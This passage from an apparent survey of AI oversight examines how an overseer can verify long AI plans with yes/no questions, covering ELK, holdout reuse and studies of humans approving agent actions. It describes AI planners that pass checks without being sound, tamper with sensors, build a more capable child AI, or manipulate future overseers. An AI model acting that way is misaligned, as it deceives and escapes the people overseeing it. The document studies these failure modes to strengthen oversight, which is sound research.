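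*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) looks at the same problem from the side of the overseer who receives a passing answer. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the attempts are correct, and wrong ones pass with probability $\epsilon$, then the chance that a passing answer is wrong is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon} .$$

For $\epsilon = 5\%$, about 5% of passing answers are wrong when half the attempts are correct, and about 83% are wrong when one in a hundred is correct. The formula assumes that correct answers always pass. A pass after many failures suggests that $\alpha$ is low, so it deserves less trust than a pass at the first attempt. When human experts rechecked samples of passing answers, the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts, and language-model judges underestimated it.

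The chance that a wrong answer passes depends on who produced it as well as on the test. On HumanEval, Iyengar finds that 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, passed the simple tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o is wrong much less often, so its passing programs can still be more reliable overall. But an authority that measured $s$ on a weak planner's mistakes would ask too few questions about a strong planner's mistakes.

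How strict a check should be also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar studied software agents that fix bugs, with a language model scoring each fix. With only one attempt, rejecting every fix that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected fixes were correct and nothing replaced them. A lenient threshold worked better with two attempts, and a stricter one worked better with four or more. This fits the $\log_2 M$ term, though wrongly rejecting a bug fix does much less harm than wrongly approving a flood-defence plan.

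### Reusing the same questions

An authority that rejects a plan will usually ask for another. The planner may have learned something about the authority's questions from the rejection, which is a problem if the authority uses the same questions to check the new plan. Machine learning has the same problem with *holdout sets*, data that researchers set aside to test their models. A researcher who keeps adjusting a model after seeing its test results can end up with one that does well on the holdout set but poorly on other data.

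In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) bound the risk of error by counting possible histories. If $k$ bits can describe everything the researcher has learned from earlier tests, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, and each leads to a particular next step. If each of those steps would go wrong with probability at most $\beta$, the step the researcher actually takes goes wrong with probability at most $2^k \beta$.

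The argument also works for an authority that draws $q$ questions at random and keeps using them. An unsound plan written without any knowledge of the questions passes with probability $2^{-q}$, so after $k$ bits of feedback the bound is $2^{k-q}$. To keep this below $\eta$, the authority needs

$$q \geq k + \log_2 \frac{1}{\eta} .$$

Twenty bits of feedback therefore count about as much as a search through a million plans.

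The authority needs fewer questions if it reveals less to the planner. Suppose the planner may submit up to twenty plans and hears only "rejected" until one passes. The only possible history before each submission is a series of rejections, so the authority has to guard against twenty plans and needs eleven questions for 99% confidence. If it also tells the planner how a rejected plan did on each of the eleven questions, the first rejection alone can reveal eleven bits, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

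Dwork and colleagues use the same principle to make a holdout set reusable. Their algorithm compares a model's results on the training data with its results on the holdout set. If the two are close, it reports only that they agree, which is a single bit. Otherwise it gives the holdout result with random noise added. The number of tests it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the researcher doesn't overfit too often.

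Without such protection, the theoretical guarantee for an ordinary holdout set is exponentially worse in the number of tests when researchers choose them adaptively, and it becomes empty once there are as many tests as data points, as the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. In practice the damage seems smaller. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes a test set of 50,000 examples that researchers have probably used thousands of times, yet the best models still did well on newly collected data. The paper's partial explanation is that, in the worst case, the number of tests needed to overfit by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of categories the model must choose from.

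That gives an overseer only limited reassurance. The researchers also wanted their models to work on new data, but a planner rewarded for approval has no such reason to hold back. The paper's worst-case protection is also weakest when there are only two categories, as in a yes/no verdict. Using new questions for every submission avoids the problem, if the authority can keep finding questions that unsound plans would fail.

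## Outcomes that the overseer's questions cannot tell apart

Sometimes an unsound plan would pass every question the overseer can ask. If every question in the overseer's repertoire has the same answer for an acceptable outcome and an unacceptable one, the overseer can't tell them apart, even if the reporter is truthful. With a small repertoire, the overseer usually just needs to ask more questions, but in this case no number of questions is enough.

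### Three questions and one mixed group

Suppose the AI offers the coastal authority several versions of the flood-defence plan, some with a tidal barrier across the harbour mouth. The authority wants a dry town, a plan within budget and an open harbour. Only a barrier can close the harbour. To keep the example small, suppose also that the authority can ask just three questions, none of which mentions the harbour. The answers sort the possible outcomes into eight groups:

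| Will the town stay dry? | Will there be a barrier? | Will the plan stay within budget? | Outcomes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Acceptable |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Yes | No | No | Unacceptable |
| Yes | Yes | No | Unacceptable |
| No | No | Yes | Unacceptable |
| No | Yes | Yes | Unacceptable |
| No | No | No | Unacceptable |
| No | Yes | No | Unacceptable |

The three answers determine the verdict in seven of the groups. The mixed group contains one outcome in which the harbour stays open and one in which it closes, and both outcomes give "yes" to all three questions.

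In general, let the repertoire consist of the questions $q_1, \dots, q_m$, and let $f$ be the acceptability function. The overseer can judge every outcome correctly exactly when, for all outcomes $x$ and $y$,

$$q_1(x) = q_1(y), \dots, q_m(x) = q_m(y) \implies f(x) = f(y) .$$

If this condition holds, the overseer can ask all $m$ questions and look up the verdict for the group. If it fails for some $x$ and $y$, even an adaptive overseer reaches the same verdict for both, and that verdict is wrong for one of them.

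The overseer can still choose which mistake to make. Suppose 30% of the plans fall in the mixed group and a tenth of those close the harbour. Approving the whole group means wrongly approving 3% of all plans, and rejecting it means wrongly rejecting 27%. An authority that is more worried about closing the harbour than about rejecting good plans could approve only plans without a barrier, and would then never approve one that closes the harbour.

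More questions help only if they separate outcomes in the mixed group that have different verdicts. Ten further questions about contractors and pumps could produce 8,192 groups without establishing whether the harbour will stay open, while asking that directly would separate the outcomes with one question. Large groups are not a problem if every outcome in them has the same verdict.

In their formal version of the problem, Friedl and colleagues exclude this difficulty by assuming that every variable in the environment has a unique name and that a question can refer to any of them. Human overseers have names for only some of the variables that matter, so they could face mixed groups even if someone trained a perfectly honest reporter.

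A truthful reporter can distinguish some outcomes that look identical to the overseer, such as those that produce the same SmartVault video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposals for training honest reporters, several of which build on this by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter can vary its answers at random, using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness, in which case the overseer learns nothing about the diamond from the extra variety.

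### Why narrow questions might still be enough

Christiano and colleagues accept that important things may happen that people can't understand or even ask about, but they see a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

Christiano and colleagues argue, in part, that people don't have to decide now what a good distant future looks like. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. The overseer then mainly needs to know whether people are safe, and they argue that this doesn't involve borderline cases as long as things are going well. If it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the overseer can reject the plan without settling the question, much as the authority could reject every plan with a barrier.

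When an overseer sees a predicted future in which people look well, the ordinary explanation is that the AI met people's needs, they went on living normal lives, and working cameras recorded it. Any other explanation requires somebody to do extra work, because footage of people could show almost anything and would otherwise show normal life only if someone had taken great care over it. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the alternatives.

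| What has happened | Should the reporter flag it? |
|---|---|
| Someone kidnapped a person and substituted a doppelganger | Yes |
| The people on camera are actors trained to look happy | Yes |
| A machine in Bob's brain makes him answer "Paris" when Alice asks for the capital of France | Yes |
| Machines in Bob's brain make him answer "7" when Alice asks for a random number | No |
| Someone swapped a chair for an identical one within the last minute | Yes |

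The two cases about Bob differ in what an ordinary person would expect. People would say that Bob answers "Paris" because he learned it and remembers it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain, this explanation is false, and a reporter that repeats it is wrong. Nobody has an explanation for "7" beyond chance, so Christiano and colleagues accept "randomness" as the answer, even though the machines are present in both cases.

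The reporter doesn't have to explain how the trick worked. It could say the doppelganger's resemblance "just happened by chance", as long as it doesn't say the doppelganger is the same person as yesterday. The reporter also doesn't have to settle what words mean. If an AI assembles a strawberry atom by atom, people may disagree about whether it is a strawberry, but "Did it grow on a plant?" has a clear answer. If the AI made the plant as well, the overseer can ask where the plant came from, and keep asking until they reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

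This argument is persuasive about harms that interfere with things people already understand. A flood-defence plan that only makes the town's streets look dry on camera contradicts people's ordinary understanding of embankments and water, and an overseer can ask about that. The argument is less persuasive about harms that work through events people attribute to chance. The case of "7" shows that the reporter may group such a harm with ordinary luck.

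### Asking whether something happened for the usual reason

An overseer who asks about doppelgangers, actors and fake pictures separately may miss a trick that nobody has thought of. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) outlines a single test for all such tricks. Researchers would first collect cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault and find an explanation for the predictor's forecast that it would appear there. For a new plan, they would test whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast.

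Even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom should fail this test. A diamond normally looks the same from one moment to the next because its atoms sit in a stable arrangement that small disturbances don't upset. The theft was an enormous disturbance, which somebody had carefully engineered to leave the same arrangement behind. The Alignment Research Center suggests that if the diamond kept appearing for the normal reason, it would be plausible to say that nobody had stolen it.

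The proposal needs a precise definition of "explanation", which the researchers didn't yet have, and a practical way to find explanations inside a large model, which they thought might be impossible. In a comment on the version that paulfchristiano (2022) posted on the AI Alignment Forum, Vaniver objected that in typical important cases people want a result to come about for an unusual reason, as with a new cure for cancer. Similarly, if the AI invents a new kind of flood gate, the town will stay dry for a reason that appears in none of the earlier cases, so the test may flag the plan along with the fraudulent ones. The authority would then have to investigate every genuine improvement.

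### Judging one day at a time

"How good are the consequences of this plan?" isn't a narrow question. Over a long enough period, answering it may require concepts that nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues mention the moral value of an alien form of life. They propose to replace this question with a chain of local ones:

1. The overseer looks at possible versions of themselves 24 hours from now and asks the reporter what happened to each. If one of them got fed and another missed a meal, the overseer would probably prefer the first.
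2. The overseer chooses which of these people to trust with later decisions. This will usually be a near-future self, but it can be someone wiser.
3. That delegate chooses the next one in the same way, and so on through a long sequence.
4. The AI picks the action that it predicts the final delegate would like best.

Today's overseer can't consult tomorrow's delegate, so the AI has to predict what that delegate would ask and choose. If there is one choice a day and each takes 20 questions, a ten-year chain contains about 73,000 questions, of which today's overseer asks only the first 20. The number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the chain, whereas the number of possible histories multiplies with every stage.

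The proposal shortens the period that each person judges, but the AI must still predict just as far ahead. If a plan produces an embankment with a weak core that will give way in year nine, every daily check before then will look fine. The plan loses out only if the AI predicts both the collapse and what the delegates will think of it afterwards. Christiano and colleagues hope that fairly rough predictions will be enough, because the AI mainly has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and leave choices open until they know what they want. Even a crude model of future people should predict that they won't want to end up powerless.

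Small errors could still make the chain fail. In a simple model, each day's choice has an independent chance of going wrong in a way that no later delegate repairs, so errors accumulate as they do between Liang's checkpoints. With a daily error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of ten years without such an error is 2.6%. A 99% chance requires an error rate of about one in 363,000. Real delegates can correct some of their predecessors' mistakes, so the model is too pessimistic in that respect.

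It underestimates the effect of errors that are each too small to count as mistakes. Suppose each delegate's judgement differs slightly from the last one's. After ten years, the total shift is typically about 60 times a single day's shift if the directions are random, and about 3,650 times if they are all the same. Each delegate compares only people who are one day apart, so the total shift can go unnoticed by everyone in the chain.

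Christiano and colleagues call this process a "bucket brigade" and regard the risk as essentially inevitable. People already make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of reaching good conclusions depends on the same kind of chain. The comparison is only partly fair, because an AI that compares many possible futures adds a complication that ordinary life mostly lacks. Picking the most trustworthy-looking delegate from a large number tends to select people who only look trustworthy, just as a planner's search tends to select plans that pass the overseer's checks without being good. Christiano and colleagues mention this danger in a note and suggest that the overseer could delegate to a probability distribution over people instead of to one person.

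### Subtle manipulation

A person looking at tomorrow's self can check that they have eaten and that nobody has shot them, but can't necessarily tell whether somebody has manipulated them. Christiano and colleagues place this problem outside narrow elicitation. Their reporter can distinguish "people look safe on camera although they are dead" from "people are safe for reasons you don't understand", but not "noise in the environment" from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand". The outcomes it can't tell apart vary, and some are very bad.

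In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. No single day of those five years looks wrong, and the final delegate in the chain is delighted with the result.

Christiano and colleagues use the fact that such manipulation is rare unless someone selects for it. Suppose the viewer could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements and had no strong preference between them beforehand. If 999 of the resulting future selves think that a world of paperclips is bad, the AI should give little weight to the one who loves it. The overseer doesn't need a question that exposes the manipulation, or to know how it worked or even that it happened. The coastal authority could similarly ask whether the council would still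 want the barrier if the public consultation had gone in most of the other ways it could have.

This method can fail when the normal outcome is rare among the possibilities the AI compares. Suppose people slowly go mad in almost any atmosphere except the one they are used to. An AI that compared many possible atmospheres would find that most future selves go mad, and would wrongly treat the sane ones as abnormal. Christiano and colleagues therefore let arguments override the average, such as the argument that one situation most resembles the conditions people are adapted to. They don't want the AI simply to trust whatever would happen by default, because an attacker may have arranged it.

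The AI also has to know what would have happened if an attacker had acted differently. It may understand that an attacker exists without being able to work out the attacker's options. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible but far from certain that rough reasoning about the attacker would be enough.

An overseer's own AI might find it easier to make future people pleased with a bad result than to produce a good one. As a more specific defence against this, Christiano and colleagues propose that the person who evaluates a future should not be one of the people living in it. If the council that approves the barrier has never heard the AI's arguments to the future council, the AI gains nothing by persuading the future council. However, the evaluators may want different things from the people they are judging for, which Christiano and colleagues count among several serious complications.

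### A predictor that no longer tracks the diamond

So far the reporter has been able to answer every question the overseer could ask. *Is ELK enough?*, an essay on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, argues that even such a reporter can fail to settle a question as simple as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

*Is ELK enough?* considers plans that permanently tamper with every sensor in a way the sensors can't reveal. From then on, the sensors receive exactly the data they would have recorded if the AI had done nothing. The essay calls this "going into the matrix". A predictor only has to predict what the sensors will show, so an efficient one could stop modeling the real diamond and use the same part of its model for the simulated diamond, which behaves as the real one would have if left undisturbed.

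A reporter that faithfully translates this model will report that the diamond is in the vault whether or not a thief has taken it, so its answer is honest but may be false. The overseer has words for both outcomes, but the predictor represents them as one, so a larger vocabulary for the diamond wouldn't separate them.

The overseer could tell these outcomes apart by asking, "Has anyone tampered with the sensors?" The predictor can take this shortcut only if it knows that the plan goes into the matrix, so it should truthfully answer "yes". But the essay then describes plans that build a second AI, a "child" more capable than the predictor. The predictor can't foresee what the child will do, only that the sensors will show the same pictures as if nothing had happened. Similarly, someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his next move but can be fairly sure of losing. The predictor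 may never work out whether there will be any tampering, so the overseer has to ask whether the plan builds an AI that *could* tamper with the sensors.

At each stage some question would reveal the problem, so the essay doesn't claim that this process makes verification impossible. It argues that there may be many more stages, and that the overseer has to know all the questions before relying on the answer to the simple one. The essay also says that such predictors may not be especially likely, but Christiano and colleagues care about them because they want methods that work in the worst case.

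Testing whether the diamond appears for the usual reason might help, but this kind of predictor uses the same part of its model for the simulated diamond as for the real one, so much of the computation behind the picture would look normal. The test would have to detect the step that triggered the switch.

A commenter on the essay replied that an AI can't exploit facts it doesn't know. The essay's author answered that the planner, which chooses the actions, may be separate from the predictor and know more than it does. The commenter usually imagined a single network in which planner, predictor and reporter share most of their computation, so that the reporter can use what the planner knows. The author agreed that the examples wouldn't really apply to such a system, and concluded that the essay shows how hard the problem is without access to the planner.

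Access to the planner helps only if the planner contains useful information. Another commenter pointed out that the simplest planner tries every sequence of actions and keeps the one the reporter rates highest. Such a planner contains no information about why a plan scores well. It could choose a plan that leads into a simulated world because the reporter's answer is "yes", and nobody would learn anything by questioning the planner.

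### Whether another AI can supply the missing question

Often the overseer would understand the decisive question but never thinks to ask it. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, somebody asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works, and the user shares it with the world. The user never asked whether the design was easy to turn into a bomb, though the model would have truthfully answered that it was.

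An assisting AI could be very useful here, because a truthful answer to one suggested question, such as "Could someone turn this into a bomb?" or "Will the harbour stay open?", is enough to split the mixed group. The assistant would need ten bits to choose from a list of 1,024 possible harms, as an attacker in a debate does to name a defective step. Christiano and colleagues recommend such help when people choose their delegates. They imagine two powerful AI systems debating which delegate to prefer, each supporting its predictions with the reporter's answers.

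They also propose training an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be mistaken. They intend it to remove errors from the reporter's training data, but it would also help an overseer look for missing questions. They expect the task to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict what will happen, what people will believe and what is true, because it can look for places where these differ. They add that a sophisticated enough critic might make people doubt anything. An authority that used such a critic might never approve a plan, even a good one.

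Harms that the overseer has no concepts for are harder to handle. The assistant would first have to teach the overseer a new concept, which goes beyond narrow elicitation, and the overseer would need a reason to trust the teaching. A catch-all question such as "Is there anything here we would object to if we understood it?" requires no teaching, but the reporter then has to predict what the overseer would value after a long education. The chain of delegates was meant to break that problem into small steps.

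Even with an excellent assistant, the authority has to decide when to stop looking for questions. If the assistant has nothing more to suggest, the authority cannot tell from this whether the plan has no other serious harms or the assistant has missed one.

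## How well people and models use short questions

A decisive question helps an overseer only if somebody thinks to ask it and the answer is right. Researchers have measured the ability to ask good questions and the ability to answer them correctly, in games and on problems with known answers. Others have studied how people approve the plans and actions of AI agents, but those plans were short, and none of these studies measures how well anyone can verify a plan lasting years.

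### Collaborative Battleship

In the board game Battleship, players try to hit ships hidden on a grid. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026) turned it into a game for two partners. The Captain sees only the squares uncovered so far and may ask up to 15 yes/no questions and fire up to 40 shots. The Spotter sees the whole eight-by-eight board but may answer only yes or no. Forty-two people played 126 games.

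The researchers score each question by its *expected information gain*, the number of bits by which its answer should reduce the Captain's uncertainty about the board. Let $p$ be the probability, given what the Captain knows, that the true answer is yes, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the Spotter gets it wrong. Then

$$EIG = H_b\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p\big) - H_b(\varepsilon),$$

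where $H_b(x)$ is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability $x$. The first term is the uncertainty about which answer the Captain will hear, and the second is the part that comes only from the Spotter's mistakes. To estimate $p$, a computer draws many boards that fit the Captain's information and finds the share for which the answer would be yes.

For example, suppose the Spotter is wrong 10% of the time. If yes and no are equally likely, the gain is $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits, the most a question can gain at this error rate. If the true answer has a 20% chance of being yes, the Captain will hear yes 26% of the time, and the gain is $0.827 - 0.469 = 0.358$ bits. If one step of the flood-defence plan has a 1% chance of being defective, asking whether it is defective would gain only 0.025 bits at the same error rate.

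People's questions gained 0.351 bits on average, about two thirds of the ceiling. A question gains about that much when the Captain can already guess its answer with 80% confidence. At that rate, an overseer would need about 28 questions to find one of 1,024 cases, compared with 19 at the ceiling. The human Spotters answered 92.5% of 931 questions correctly.

*Bayesian experimental design* can improve the choice of questions. A language model proposes up to ten questions, a computer calculates the expected information gain of each, and the Captain asks the one with the highest gain. In tests with three models, this raised the average expected gain by up to 0.227 bits per question. The best average was about 0.50 bits, or 94.2% of the ceiling. The method also nearly eliminated questions whose answers the Captain could already work out, which fell from 18.5% to 0.2% of the questions from Llama-4-Scout,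 a small model from Meta.

Better questions alone hardly improved the weaker models' play, because the models didn't use the answers to choose good shots. When the computer also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against the human players rose from 8% to 82%. An overseer could likewise get informative answers about a plan and still reach the wrong verdict.

The method requires a way to sample possible outcomes with realistic probabilities. This is easy for a Battleship board, but Grand and colleagues say that in other settings researchers may first have to train a model of the world. Expected information gain can also favour the wrong questions for deciding whether to approve a plan. The answer to "Will all 1,024 steps be sound?" is almost certainly no, so an overseer who always asked the most informative question would ask it very late, although it could settle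 the verdict at once.

### Finding one document among 1,024

A second game matches the task of locating one faulty step among 1,024. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026), a language model sees the opening paragraphs of up to 1,024 Wikipedia articles and asks yes/no questions to find a secretly chosen one. Another copy of the same model, which sees only the chosen paragraph, answers. The questioner gets exactly as many questions as a perfect player would need.

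| Paragraphs | Questions | Games won by the five leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 36 of 40 |
| 64 | 6 | 30 of 40 |
| 256 | 8 | 25 of 40 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 22 of 40 |

The win rate falls by about 7% with each extra question. Potash interprets this as a 92.8% chance of getting any given round right. That would imply winning 47% of the ten-question games, somewhat less than the observed 55%, so the figure matches the decline per question better than the win rate itself. By the same reasoning, a model would need to get each round right 98.6% of the time to have an even chance of getting fifty rounds in a row right.

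Wrong answers and questions that fail to separate the last few candidates cause roughly equal shares of the losses. The sixth model, Claude Opus 5, won only 28 of its 68 games across all sizes, and its losses came mostly from wrong answers. Three AI judges all agreed on 34 of these wrong answers, and 32 of those were a false "no". The same error would be dangerous in a reporter asked whether any step is defective, because it would hide a real defect.

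Good opening questions also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 got "yes" answers to 49% of their opening questions, or almost exactly one bit per question, while Claude Opus 5 got "yes" answers to only 22%, or 0.76 bits per question. At that rate, ten questions would leave about five candidates instead of one, although part of the shortfall may come from the false "no" answers. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 made much use of alphabetical questions, such as whether a name began with a numeral or a letter from A to G. Such questions can split the set evenly, as "Is it among steps 1 to 512?" does.

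A single wrong answer usually loses the game, but four more questions would be enough to correct one wrong answer among 1,024 cases. An overseer with a slightly larger question budget could therefore do better than these win rates suggest. The study is also small, with only eight games per model for most of the sizes tested.

*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) compares leading models with an optimal questioner on sets of 25 and 100 items. It also finds that models make steady progress but ask avoidable questions. In *Forty Questions* (2026), the task is to recognize a language model from its one-word answers. Ten well-chosen questions identified the right model 81.1% of the time, about as often as fifteen random ones.

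### A weaker model questions a stronger one

In these games the questioner knows all the possible answers, but an overseer checking a complicated plan often doesn't. An experiment with two Anthropic models comes closer to the overseer's situation. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Claude Haiku, solved a problem and then asked the stronger Claude Opus ten yes/no questions about the solution. Opus could see the correct answer when it replied, which made it close to a truthful reporter. Haiku then revised its solution.

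After Opus answered its questions, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not on the easier sets, and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. But Haiku might have improved just by reconsidering its work, so the researchers also had it answer its own questions. The table gives the percentage of these problems Haiku got right in each version, including one in which Opus wrote both the questions and the answers.

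| Problem set | Problems | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| Algebra | 85 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| Geometry | 51 | 28.1 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Number theory | 12 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 63.9 |
| Multiple-choice science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 31.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
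| Short programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 | 51.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 13.1 |

The ten answers from Opus added at most about nine percentage points, and on algebra and competition mathematics Haiku did slightly better on its own. Allowing 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. Better questions, written by Opus, helped more on two of the harder sets, raising the success rate from 38% to 52% on short programs and from 8% to 13% on Humanity's Last Exam.

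The multiple-choice problems show how much information Haiku wasted. Each has four options, so two correctly answered questions are enough, starting with "Is it A or B?" Haiku generally didn't ask about the options, and it solved only 40% of the problems after ten questions. A small model could get the first five decimal places of $\sqrt{17}$ from 17 yes/no questions, although Rinberg and colleagues suggest that no series of them would work. There are only 100,000 possibilities, and the model can find the right one by bisection.

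The transcripts suggest that Haiku often failed because its questions missed the actual error. In one algebra problem, Opus confirmed every step of Haiku's factorization, but Haiku had set up the problem wrongly and never asked about the setup. When writing programs, it asked about unusual inputs and coding style instead of the bug. A coastal authority could make the same mistake by checking every embankment without asking whether the plan protects against the right kind of flood.

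Some evidence suggests that models are better at recognizing a good question than at thinking of one. *Re-Search* (2026) describes a 30-question game based on 200 research papers, in which four models each proposed a question every round and one of them chose which to ask. Final scores were between 5.19 and 5.34 whichever model chose, more than a point above what the weaker models achieved alone. Choosing at random from the same proposals gave 4.43. If the same is true of people, an AI that suggests questions could help an overseer considerably, as long as the overseer chooses which to ask.

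### Grading finished work with yes/no criteria

Evaluators already use long lists of yes/no criteria to judge complicated AI work. In PaperBench, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, AI agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, an average of about 416 per paper. Each rubric is a tree that breaks the replication into smaller and smaller parts. A grader marks each requirement at the ends of the branches as met or not met, and the marks combine into a score.

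Grading so many criteria would take a person a long time, so a language model does most of it. The best automatic grader reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human grading, where 1 means perfect agreement. That may be good enough to compare AI agents, since a few wrong marks barely change a score built from hundreds. Under the flood-defence rule, however, one wrong mark can reverse the verdict. PaperBench also grades finished code and results, and the papers' authors helped to write its rubrics. An authority judging a new plan has no finished result to inspect and nobody who already knows what a successful one looks like.

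### People reviewing plans

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI plans for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. The warm-up plan had four steps, and each later plan had six. Three of the plans contained a planted error, either a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. The draft that came with each of these plans followed the plan, including its error.

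Before giving a final judgement, one group of participants had to say what the AI had assumed in choosing a step. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance on the AI most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both exercises seemed to bring no further benefit and may have been harmful. But participants thought the question about a failed or changed step was more helpful, so an overseer's own impression may be a poor guide to which questions work.

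Step-by-step checking can also miss omissions, as in the plan with the missing step. An overseer could ask whether each of the six listed steps is sound, get six truthful yeses and still approve a defective plan. Similarly, all 1,024 steps of the flood-defence plan could be sound even if the plan has no evacuation route. The authority would need to ask about the whole result, with a question such as "Can everyone leave the town in time?"

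Plausible errors are another difficulty. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using AI agents for everyday tasks, suggests participants may easily have ignored steps that were "convincingly wrong".

An outline can also hide mistakes that appear only when the AI carries it out. In the flood-defence plan, an official might approve "Order steel for the gates" and never see that the order specifies the wrong grade. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a later action's details. Showing people every action may not solve the problem, because they may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Zhu and Cai argue this from the design of such systems and don't measure how often it happens.

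### People approving single actions

An action can look harmless when the reason to refuse it is in earlier steps. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people catch such cases. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, and each volunteer saw one of four displays:

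| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

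Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final drop, from 32.5% to 24.2%, is large enough to matter but could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two displays.

Half the requests were unsafe, so a perfect verdict would have carried one bit of information. The approval rates imply that people's verdicts carried about 0.13 bits with the short description and 0.30 bits with the consequence display, which was the best display.

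If the authority's engineers performed equally well on the 1,024 flood-defence steps, checking them all would take more than nine hours. The engineers would wrongly reject about 145 sound steps, and if exactly one step were defective, they would have a 24% chance of approving it. These figures are only a rough illustration, because judging an agent's next action is a different task from judging one step of a long plan.

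Hossain and colleagues also tested the automatic monitor that would supply the consequence display in practice. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block suspicious actions, the share of cases in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor depends on a trusted record of what the agent has already done, which doesn't exist for a plan that hasn't started.

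### Approval after many requests

People may check less carefully as requests pile up. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents handling files and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, someone who approves running a short script also approves whatever code it contains.

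Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also say they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when in a hurry. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that developers check less closely as the number of requests in a session grows, but leaves this for later studies to test.

The largest measurement concerns finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers. Between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews, ordered by each reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. In the second half of their own records, 52% of reviewers approved more often than in the first half, but 28% approved less often.

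The reviewers may have grown careless, and the fall in comments supports this. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more generous towards everyone. But Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure code quality. If the agents' code improved, the reviewers may have been right to approve more of it and comment less.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. This can work well for software if the user can undo the agent's changes. It is much less useful for a flood-defence plan if the first sign of trouble comes after the authority has bought the land and built the embankments.
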